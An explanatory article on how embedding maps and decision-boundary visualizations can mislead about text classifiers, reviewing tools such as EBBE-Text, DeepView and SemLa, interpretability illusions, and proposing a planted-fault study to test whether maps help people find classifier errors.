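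All this applies only to the vectors that a linear head receives. If another layer lies between the mapped vectors and the head, the boundaries can curve and a label's region can split into several pieces.

### A decision that the map leaves out

Suppose the embeddings have only three coordinates, which are uncorrelated, average zero and have variances of 9, 4 and 0.25. The classifier's head uses only the third coordinate and assigns label A if it is positive and label B if it is negative. PCA to two dimensions keeps the first two coordinates, which hold 13 of the 13.25 units of variance, or 98%. The map scores very well on the usual measure, the share of variance kept, but it omits the only coordinate that determines the label.

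One text has the embedding (1, 1, 0.5) and another has (1, 1, −0.5). Both appear at (1, 1) on the map, but the classifier labels the first A and the second B. Neither text is unusual, since each is only one standard deviation from the average in the third coordinate. If the map were coloured by predicted label, A and B would be evenly mixed throughout. The classifier separates the labels perfectly, but a practitioner looking at the map would probably conclude that it can't tell them apart.

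The distance between the two embeddings in the full space is also a poor guide to the decision here. It is 1, compared with about 5 for two random texts, so the texts look similar there as well.

With two labels, the practitioner can plot the score difference $(w_i-w_j)\cdot h + (b_i-b_j)$ on the horizontal axis and use PCA on the rest of the embedding for the vertical axis. With 77 labels, the practitioner can project the 77 scores instead of the 1,024 embedding values, after subtracting each text's average score. This removes exactly the directions that have no effect on the probabilities. It also hides any distinction that the encoder computes but the head doesn't use, so it's worth mapping both the scores and the embeddings. If two labels overlap in the scores but not in the embeddings, retraining the head alone might be enough to separate them.

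Networks can learn representations much like the one in this example. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input. The easy answer was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new inputs, using the same kind of linear decision for each. But the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the decision, and the hard one for only about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy answer and almost no trace of the hard one.

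Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features learned first take up more of the variance. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. How common a feature is in the data also matters. The researchers found such biases in transformers too, the type of network that includes BERT. In a bank's classifier, the broad distinction between top-ups and exchange rates is probably easier to learn than the distinction between failed and reverted top-ups. If so, a map could give much more room to the first, although a fine-grained classifier needs both. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers' network was trained on two separate questions, not on a choice among many labels.

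The same bias affects comparisons between models. A network that had learned both tasks had representations very similar to those of a network that had learned only the easy one. So retraining a classifier to separate two difficult labels may have worked even if the map hardly changes. A sparse autoencoder doesn't avoid the problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that training an autoencoder to minimise squared error favours high-variance features, so the autoencoder may neglect others that the model needs.

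### Drawing the boundary between two labels

Some tools add the decision boundary to the picture. Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2022), in *EBBE-Text*, present one for classifiers with two labels, where a single weight vector $w$ (the difference between the two labels' vectors) and a single bias $b$ settle every decision. For each text, the tool finds the nearest point on the boundary:

$$u = h - \frac{w\cdot h+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

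The distance from the text to that point is $|w\cdot h+b|/\lVert w\rVert$.

Take $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $h=(3,1)$. Then $w\cdot h+b = 9+4-5 = 8$, and $w$ has length 5, so the text is $8/5=1.6$ from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is

$$u = (3,1)-\tfrac{8}{25}(3,4) = (2.04,\,-0.28),$$

and $3\times2.04-4\times0.28-5$ is indeed 0. The formula in the paper leaves out $b$, so it is right only when the boundary passes through the origin. In this example it would give (1.44, −1.08), which is well inside the other label's region.

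EBBE-Text then links each text and each boundary point to its nearest neighbours, four by default, and weights the links as UMAP does. It deletes the weakest links in any group with more than 800 points or 3,200 links, and combines groups that have too few boundary points with others to form larger ones. If a merged group is too large, the tool splits it again. The resulting groups, called localities, each contain similar texts and a nearby stretch of the boundary.

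When the user opens a locality, the boundary appears as a straight vertical line. Texts on the left have one predicted label and texts on the right have the other. The colours show the gold labels. The further a text is from the line, the more certain the classifier is. A text's height depends on the heights of its neighbours, which keeps similar texts together. So the horizontal position reflects the classifier's decision in a definite way, unlike a position on a t-SNE map.

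In one case study, a version of GPT-2 sorted 8,972 news headlines into real and fake. It labelled 702 real headlines as fake but only 2 fake ones as real. The headlines it called fake were at most 4 units from the decision boundary in localities with errors, but rarely closer than 6 in localities without errors. Delaforge and colleagues concluded that the boundary should be further towards the fake side. They couldn't have worked this out from a t-SNE map, which showed correctly and wrongly labelled headlines next to each other but not their distances to the boundary. Testing the repair would require new headlines, since these came from the test set.

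Another case study concerned a classifier of Amazon reviews. One review seemed positive except for its ending, where the customer mentioned that the product had never arrived. When the researchers deleted the ending, the classifier labelled the rest positive. The map helped them find the review, but they had to edit it to test whether the ending explained its label. They also found that the classifier treated reviews containing "disappointed" as negative in one neighbourhood and very differently in another, so an explanation that fits one neighbourhood may not fit the next.

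Distance to the boundary measures certainty only if the weight vector stays the same. In the worked example, a distance of 1.6 and a weight vector of length 5 give a score difference of 8, or a probability of 99.97%. With a weight vector of length 1, the same distance would give a probability of 83%. All distances are comparable in a two-label classifier because it has only one such vector, but with 77 labels they are comparable only within a pair of labels, since each pair has its own vector.

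A practitioner can still use the formula for any pair of labels, with $w=w_i-w_j$ and $b=b_i-b_j$. But a third label may have the highest score at the point $u$. If "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" both score 2 there and "pending top-up" scores 3, that part of the boundary has no effect on any prediction. For a text with predicted label $i$, the distance to the nearest real change of label is

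$$m(h) = \min_{j\neq i}\frac{s_i-s_j}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert}.$$

This takes one small calculation for each of the other 76 labels. The label $j$ with the smallest value is the one the classifier could most easily switch to. A practitioner can't reliably identify that label from the map.

### Colouring the whole plane

Other methods produce decision boundary maps, which colour every pixel, including those in empty areas. After projecting the data, the program uses an inverse projection to turn each pixel's position back into a full vector. It then runs the classifier on that vector and colours the pixel by the predicted label. In *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021), a neural network learns the inverse projection from examples of positions and their original vectors.

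DeepView, from Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, also changes the projection, so that it takes the classifier's decisions into account. To measure the distance between $x$ and $y$, the program places points $p_0,\dots,p_n$ at equal intervals along the straight line between them and adds up

$$d(x,y)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(f(p_{i-1}),f(p_i)\big)+\lambda\,d_S(p_{i-1},p_i)\Big].$$

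Here $f(p)$ is the list of label probabilities at point $p$, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much two such lists differ (the Jensen–Shannon distance), $d_S$ is the ordinary distance, and $\lambda$ controls how much the ordinary distance counts. The intermediate points matter when two items have the same label but a region with another label lies between them. The probabilities change on the way into that region and again on the way out, so the two items end up far apart.

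UMAP then projects these distances. In the three-coordinate example, this would separate the two texts at (1, 1), because their label probabilities differ. But the map is then partly built from the predictions it is supposed to explain. When $\lambda$ is small, texts with different predictions look well separated even if their embeddings barely differ. A DeepView map is therefore useful for seeing how the classifier divides the data, but it isn't evidence that the embeddings separate two labels.

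*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) measured a more basic limit of the coloured background. Each pixel stands for one vector, so the picture covers only a thin surface through the embedding space. At position (1, 1) in the earlier example, the inverse projection has to return a single vector, perhaps (1, 1, 0), which is exactly on the boundary. Any colour the pixel gets will be wrong for one of the two texts.

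Wang and Telea first used a dataset with three features so they could draw the real boundaries of six classifiers next to the surfaces. The boundary lines on the coloured maps were the places where the surfaces cut through the real boundaries. With a decision tree, one label's region was in two separate pieces, and only one of the three mapping methods showed both.

They then tested higher-dimensional data. They projected each dataset to two dimensions and back, and counted how many directions held 95% of the variance among nearby points. In the table below, DBM is the original decision boundary map, and SDBM is a version that learns the projection and its inverse together.

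| Data | Directions in the original | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters in 100 dimensions | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Smartphone readings of people's activities | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

DeepView did best because its surface bends to pass close to the data. But when the researchers tested the pixels instead of the data points, even DeepView averaged only 2.2 directions. DBM and SDBM surfaces are smoother and pass further from the data. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections*, a follow-up study, found that smoother surfaces generally fit the data less closely. An earlier comparison of the same three methods, *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (2023), found that none was consistently best.

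*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. For each item, its network stores 16 extra numbers that hold some of the information the projection loses. The user picks a place on the map and pulls the surface there towards a chosen item, so the inverse projection passes through parts of the space it would otherwise miss. The user still sees one surface at a time, and the researchers concentrated on images.

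#### Projecting Shapley values

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) projects Shapley values instead of the original data. The Shapley value of an input feature, such as a pixel, is the feature's average effect on the classifier's output over many combinations of the other features. Two pictures of the digit 2 in different colours can be far apart as data but have similar Shapley values if the classifier relies on the same features in both. The program then trains an inverse projection from the map back to the original data, so that the classifier can label each pixel of the map.

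The researchers measured map accuracy, the share of items that lie on a pixel with the label the classifier gives them.

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, original data | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Photographs in four categories (CIFAR-4) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

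The improvement on house numbers is large. The ordinary map broke into tiny fragments and made the classifier look poor, even though it was right 95.3% of the time. On the other two datasets, map accuracy fell. With the four categories of photographs, more than half the items had the wrong background colour on either map, so neither map is a reliable guide to the classifier.

On the house-number map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions, for light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones. The researchers filtered the images of those two digits to remove brightness and trained a new classifier, which was 1.3% more accurate. This gain is hard to interpret because in practice nobody could filter only the 3s and 7s among new images without already knowing which digits they show.

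ShapDBM took about 21 hours on the house numbers, or 3 hours with a sample of 10,000 images. It also doesn't transfer directly to text. An image has the same pixels in the same places every time, whereas two queries contain different words. A practitioner could use the numbers in the embedding as the features instead. For a linear head and independent features, the Shapley value of the $k$th number for label $i$'s score is simply

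$$w_{ik}\,(h_k-\bar h_k),$$

where $\bar h_k$ is its average over all texts. In the three-coordinate example, the first two values are always zero because the head gives those coordinates no weight, so a map of the Shapley values would separate A from B. This costs almost nothing to compute. But it covers only the head's contribution and leaves out how the encoder turned words into numbers.

A coloured background is harder to interpret for text than for images. Espadoto and colleagues show the image for whatever position the user points at, so a handwritten 0 gradually becomes a 6 as the mouse moves. For a text classifier, the inverse projection produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. The user therefore can't read what the classifier is labelling in the empty areas of the map.

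### Believable explanations and faithful ones

Researchers judge an explanation by its faithfulness to what the model computes and by its plausibility, which is how believable it is to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Battogtokh and colleagues warn that it can then lead people to take the wrong action. Faithfulness is difficult to measure, and researchers do not agree on the best method. Some erase the words that an explanation treats as important and see how the prediction changes. Others test whether the prediction can be guessed from the explanation alone.

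Texts in the same area of a map usually have something in common, so plausible explanations are easy to find. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading these can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used BERT-base, without fine-tuning, to embed 624,712 sentences from four sources. They then chose individual neurons, which are single numbers in the embedding, and for each one read the ten sentences with the highest values in a given source.

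The top sentences for neuron 221 varied with the source of the text. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any one of these sources alone would have supported a confident explanation that the others contradict. On average, the researchers found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources.

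Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in the embedding space, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear pattern among a direction's top sentences isn't evidence that the model uses that direction for anything in particular.

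Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each source occupies its own part of the embedding space. Second, sentences at the far end of a direction are often close neighbours, which tend to be alike in meaning. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and one annotator found almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

This is a stronger argument against naming a map's axes than against interpreting its neighbourhoods. Calling the horizontal axis of a PCA map "complaint" because complaints fall on the left and questions on the right is the same inference as calling neuron 221 a detector of song titles. The similarity between neighbouring sentences was real, and the UMAP map of all four sources had coherent clusters at every scale. But a topic shared by neighbouring sentences doesn't show that the topic caused the classifier's decision.

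Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. A bank could check whether a pattern in its app messages also appears in emails, or in messages from another month. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that help predict one specific next word, argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because its text comes from a varied collection. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

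#### When a simplified model stops matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a different problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, either by keeping only the vectors' main directions or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

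With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who had studied only the four directions would have underestimated the original model. But another simplified model, which attended to a single earlier bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting than in training.

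The researchers saw a similar gap with computer code. They trained models on Java functions, then simplified one part of the models at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on programming languages outside the training data. The match was worst for words that had appeared earlier in the function, where simplifying one part left 75% of the predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in another language.

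These were small models, and the simplified vectors were inside the attention mechanism, whereas a map displays the final embeddings. But the test is easy to adapt. A practitioner can rebuild each held-out embedding from its first two principal directions, pass it through the head and count how often the predicted label stays the same. This share measures how many decisions depend only on what is visible on the PCA map, and with 77 labels it will probably be low. The practitioner should then repeat the test on a new kind of message, because a high share on familiar messages may not carry over.

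Researchers have since argued about what counts as an illusion. Makelov et al. (2023) warned that swapping part of a model's internal vectors between inputs can also produce misleading explanations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov et al. saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated the method. This dispute is about experiments that intervene in a model, so it doesn't weaken the case against trusting patterns in a handful of examples.

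### When nearness is good evidence

With a linear head, if a text's embedding $h$ is a distance $m(h)$ from the nearest decision boundary, every text closer to it than $m(h)$ gets the same predicted label. In the EBBE-Text example, $m(h)$ is 1.6, so a neighbour at a distance of 1.2 must have the same predicted label, but one at a distance of 2 could have a different one. The two texts in the three-coordinate example are 1 apart and only 0.5 from the boundary, so their distance doesn't guarantee that they get the same label.

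Many neighbours will be too far away for the guarantee. For those, the practitioner can measure how often nearness and predictions agree:

1. Take held-out texts and the vectors that the head receives.
2. For each text, find the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space and compute the share with the same *predicted* label. Gold labels would answer a different question, namely whether the classifier is right.
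3. Do the same with the ten nearest neighbours on the map. If the share is much lower, the projection has lost part of the connection between position and decision.
4. Compute both shares separately for each label and for the texts with the smallest $m(h)$.

Schulz and colleagues use a similar check for DeepView. They predict each point's label by a vote among its five nearest neighbours on the map, and count how often the vote matches the classifier's prediction. For text, it makes sense to take the vote in the embedding space as well.

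The last step matters because the average can hide the difficult cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ten nearest neighbours share a query's predicted label 92% of the time across BANKING77's 3,080 test queries. The rate might be only 61% for the 500 queries closest to a boundary, which would make it 98% for the other 2,580. Nearness would then be strong evidence of the classifier's behaviour over most of the map, but much weaker evidence at the boundaries, where many of the errors are likely to be.

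High agreement is evidence that the classifier gives similar texts the same label, but not that it does so for the same reason. To test whether the reason is the same, the practitioner can make the same edit to both texts in each pair of neighbours, such as replacing "card" with "one", and compare how far their scores shift. If the shifts are much more alike for neighbours than for random pairs with the same predicted label, the classifier probably relies on that word in the same way for both neighbours.

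## How well the tools have been tested

Six experts in language technology tried SemLa over two rounds of interviews and gave it ratings close to the maximum. But no published study seems to have measured whether people find more real faults with an embedding map than with a confusion table and a text search. The best controlled evidence on finding faults from embeddings comes from studies of image classifiers.

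### What the experts thought of SemLa

For the first round, Battogtokh and colleagues interviewed three industry experts who worked on conversational systems for client companies. Each interview took about 90 minutes. After background questions and a tour of the tool, the expert spent 45 to 60 minutes on four set tasks, thinking aloud, and then filled in a survey. The researchers used BANKING77 for the demonstration, partly because real customers' messages are private.

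All three experts strongly agreed that SemLa was useful, that it clarified individual predictions and that it revealed groups within a label. Two strongly agreed that it helped identify a model's weaknesses, and the third somewhat agreed. Only one strongly agreed that the displays were intuitive. Each had a different favourite feature: the contrastive explanations, the confusion table combined with the view of each word's contribution to similarity, and the local words on the map. They asked for a way to compare models, clearer headings on the charts that link words, and notes on how the tool calculates its values. The researchers then added the comparison mode and the headings.

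Five experts took part in the second round. Two had been in the first, one was a colleague from the same industrial team, and two were academic researchers. The interviews followed the same plan but used other datasets, including HWU64 and a set of texts labelled by emotion. The average rating was 5 out of 5 for understanding the model as a whole, explaining single predictions, finding weaknesses and finding groups within labels. It was 4.8 for clarifying individual labels and for distinguishing similar ones.

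All five experts praised the comparison mode, and four praised the map. The three from industry said SemLa would reduce the manual work of looking for biases and help them present the results to other people. An academic with a strong background in explanation methods singled out the chart that combines several measures of word importance, which most of the others only acknowledged. Two experts wanted more guidance, such as tutorials or default settings for common tasks, because the tool offers so many options.

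The paper's account of the two rounds is inconsistent. It dates the first to February 2022, nine months before the project began, so February 2023 is more likely. For the second round, it lists five participants but later mentions six. This makes little difference to the ratings. If people gave whole-number ratings, an average of 4.8 means that one person gave a 4 and the rest gave a 5, whether there were five people (24/5 = 4.8) or six (29/6 ≈ 4.83).

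Nearly every rating is a 5, so the ratings can't show which parts of the tool work best. Some of the raters also had a stake in the result. The team leader had helped set the requirements from the first meeting, and the other returning expert had already suggested changes. The two academics joined only for the second round and gave ratings about as high, which is some evidence that the high ratings weren't due only to loyalty.

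A bigger problem is that nobody did the same tasks with another tool, and the researchers didn't measure speed or check whether the experts' conclusions were correct. Someone can reach a wrong conclusion with a tool and still give it the top rating for finding weaknesses. In SemLa's own case study, for example, the explanation that the word "card" caused errors was easy to believe, but the evidence for it was weak.

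### Tests of EBBE-Text and DeepNLPVis

Delaforge and colleagues tested whether people could correctly read EBBE-Text, their tool for showing the boundary between two labels. They gave 21 master's students 23 multiple-choice questions about its display of Amazon reviews. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The students got 90% right on the overview of localities and 85% on the decision boundary and the distances to it. They got only 64% right when they had to locate a text on PCA, t-SNE or UMAP plots and in the boundary view. Only two questions covered this task, but the result fits the researchers' comment that people found distances between points hard to judge.

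For every question, the students' answers differed significantly from an even spread over the four options. This is a weak test, because a question would also pass if most students chose the same wrong answer. The students mistook a selected text for its neighbour, so the researchers added a black circle around the selected text. The study shows that beginners can read most of the display, but the researchers didn't ask them to find a fault in a classifier.

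Seven data science researchers also rated EBBE-Text on a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 7. It scored 6.09 for saving time, 5.89 for insight, 5.44 for confidence and 5.11 for giving an overall picture. The time score is the researchers' opinion, since nobody timed them. The lowest of the 21 individual ratings, 4.67, was for showing data quality problems, which matters to anyone looking for wrong labels.

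Li and colleagues evaluated DeepNLPVis, their tool for comparing two labels at a time, with experts they had already worked with. Two of the experts tried it in case studies, and the researchers then held five interviews of 50 to 70 minutes. The experts needed 25.5 minutes on average to get used to the tool but thought the effort worthwhile. They wanted it to use their feedback to correct the model semi-automatically, and to handle other tasks with many more classes, such as translation.

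In one case study, an expert examined a BERT classifier of film reviews. The word "dvd" occurred in 39 negative and 14 positive training texts, and the classifier treated it as negative. The expert deleted "dvd" and one other such word from the data, corrected two contradictory labels and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier no longer made eight of the earlier mistakes, but the paper doesn't report its overall accuracy, so it may have made new ones.

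The expert also added a small module to the classifier, and accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%. The paper calls this test accuracy, but the percentages match whole numbers of texts only in the validation set of 872 texts, where the gain is six. Nobody checked whether an expert without the tool would have made the same change.

Evaluations like these are normal in the field. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers about visual tools for machine learning. All of them used case studies, and about two-thirds also collected users' opinions. Only eight measured how well people performed, and 19 described or measured the effect of a change on the model. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that a successful example shows that a tool can help, but not that it helps on average. They also criticise researchers for consulting the same few experts during design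 and evaluation, and for not reporting how long they searched before finding a good example.

### Planting faults in image classifiers

It's hard to tell how many faults a tool has missed without a complete list of them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved this problem by planting the faults themselves. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares, but mislabelled the training examples for one to three chosen kinds of picture. The classifiers were almost always wrong on those kinds, which the researchers call blind spots, and about 99% accurate on other pictures.

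They then tested four programs that search for blind spots, including their own, PlaneSpot. For each label, PlaneSpot projects the classifier's embeddings of the images to two dimensions, using a method similar to t-SNE. It adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate, looks for clusters and ranks them by their errors.

A cluster $G$ counts as part of a blind spot $B$ if

$$\frac{|G\cap B|}{|G|}\ge 0.8,$$

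and the program has found $B$ if such clusters together cover at least 80% of it. For example, a cluster of 20 pictures with 17 from the blind spot counts, because 17/20 is 85%. If the blind spot has 50 pictures, the program's clusters must include at least 40 of them. A cluster that isn't part of any blind spot is a false discovery.

The researchers repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes, lowering both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

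| Program | Blind spots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

They couldn't calculate false discoveries for the photographs, since those classifiers probably also had natural blind spots that nobody had listed.

PlaneSpot's results are encouraging for maps, because it did at least as well as the other programs using only two dimensions and the classifier's confidence. But it missed about half the blind spots in the photographs. All four programs also did worse when a classifier had more blind spots, often because they merged several into one. This matters for a classifier with 77 similar labels, which may well have more than three blind spots.

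PlaneSpot finds clusters automatically, without a person looking at a map. Plumb and colleagues inspected maps of several well-known datasets by eye and found that some known blind spots formed small or oddly shaped clusters that a standard clustering program would probably miss. A person might notice them, but the researchers acknowledged that nobody had systematically compared automatic clustering with people using a map.

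### Do people draw the right conclusions?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested what people conclude from groups of errors. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where the classifier did badly. The sets came from PlaneSpot, Domino or a random sample of errors. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

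The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching photographs to score 136 of them. The share of correct descriptions was 73% with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found the most planted faults in the earlier study, so the tool that scores best in an automatic test may not be the one that helps people most.

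Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all scored descriptions based on the two programs. Plumb and colleagues explain that this can happen because a program that searches for errors may leave out the photographs the classifier got right. If a classifier gets 90% of photographs of zebras with people right, the program may collect only the other 10%, and anyone who sees that group will conclude that the classifier can't handle zebras with people.

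Three students described each set, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the sets from the two programs.

Both studies concern images, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to text. People can take in 20 photographs at a glance, but they have to read 20 queries one by one. The students also saw the photographs in a grid, without a map. However, the zebra problem depends only on how the examples are selected, so it also occurs in text, as with the word "card" in SemLa's case study. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore uses a group of errors only to form hypotheses, and tests each one on all the examples that fit it.

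*Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) provides a benchmark that measures how well automatic methods find groups of errors in text classification. It doesn't show whether a map helps a person find them.

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether embedding maps help people find a text classifier's errors. In *Texture* (2025), participants used embeddings to explore their own texts and rated the tool 4.6 out of 5 for making similar texts easier to find than in their usual workflow, but they weren't looking for classifier errors. *VibE* (2025) covers error analysis, but for image models, and its evidence comes from case studies and user feedback.

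*Ptolemy* (2026) studies general data analysis, but its experimental design is useful here. Twelve people each used a tree, a map on which distance reflects meaning, and a canvas on which position has no meaning. Comparing the map with the canvas shows whether meaningful positions help, or whether people benefit just from seeing everything spread out.

### A test with planted faults

Researchers have already planted faults in text classifiers to test tools that don't use a map. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) tested a program that searches for phrases a classifier relies on too heavily. They put meaningless phrases, such as "one two three four", at the start of 20% or 80% of the training texts. Either 60% or 90% of the texts with a given phrase had the same label. At 80% and 90%, the program found the planted phrases in three of the four datasets.

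They left the test texts unchanged, which wouldn't work for testing a map. If no held-out text contains the phrase, the phrase causes no errors for the map to show.

The following test is a proposal, and it would show whether a map of BANKING77 helps:

1. Plant six faults in a classifier, two of each kind. For wrong labels, relabel all the "failed top-up" training queries about one situation as "reverted top-up". For a misleading word, add "today" to most training queries under one label and to some held-out queries under others. For a gap in the data, remove one way of phrasing a request from the training set but keep it in the held-out set.
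2. Train a second classifier without the faults, and check that the first does much worse on the affected held-out texts. This matters because planting can fail. With photographs, only 65 of the 90 classifiers that Plumb and colleagues trained learned all their intended blind spots.
3. Recruit people who had no part in designing the tool, and assign them to groups at random. Give one group a confusion table and a text search, and the other the same tools plus the map. A third group could get a map with shuffled positions, like the canvas in *Ptolemy*. Everyone gets the same total time, including the time to learn the tool.
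4. Ask each person to write down every suspected fault, with the labels, the affected texts and the likely cause. Somebody who doesn't know which tools the person used then compares these claims with the list of planted faults.
5. Test the remaining claims on new texts, because the classifier will have natural faults as well. A claim that fails is a false finding.
6. Record how long each correct finding took.

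Suppose someone makes eight claims, of which four match planted faults, one identifies a natural fault and three are wrong. If six faults were planted, that person found 67% of them, and 38% of the claims were false. Both figures matter because a tool that encourages people to make more claims could raise both.

The study would need more people than the earlier evaluations had. If the number of faults found has a standard deviation of 1.5, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one fault requires about

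$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{1.5}{1}\right)^2 \approx 35$$

people in each group. With five people per group, only a difference of nearly three faults would be likely to show up.

The test is also worth running with different numbers of labels, since the map will probably help more with 77 labels than with ten. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a second study should use an ordinary classifier and check every claim on new texts, as Johnson and colleagues did.

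The same points form a checklist for judging any new tool. This is how the three text tools do on it:

| Question | SemLa | DeepNLPVis | EBBE-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tried it? | Six experts, some of whom had influenced the design | Experts the researchers had worked with | Seven researchers and 21 students |
| Did they do the same tasks with another tool? | No | No | No |
| Did anyone check their answers? | No | No | Yes, on reading the display |
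| Did anyone count false findings? | No | No | No |
| Did anyone measure time? | No | Only the time to learn the tool | No |
| Did a repair raise accuracy? | Yes, by 7 of 3,080 queries, against 3 with unfiltered training | Yes, by 6 of 872 texts, with no comparison | Not tested |

A company considering such a tool can run a small version of the test in a day or two. One colleague plants two or three faults in a copy of the company's classifier, and the others look for them, half with the map and half without. A test this small can't measure the map's average benefit, but it may show whether people using the map draw false conclusions about the classifier.
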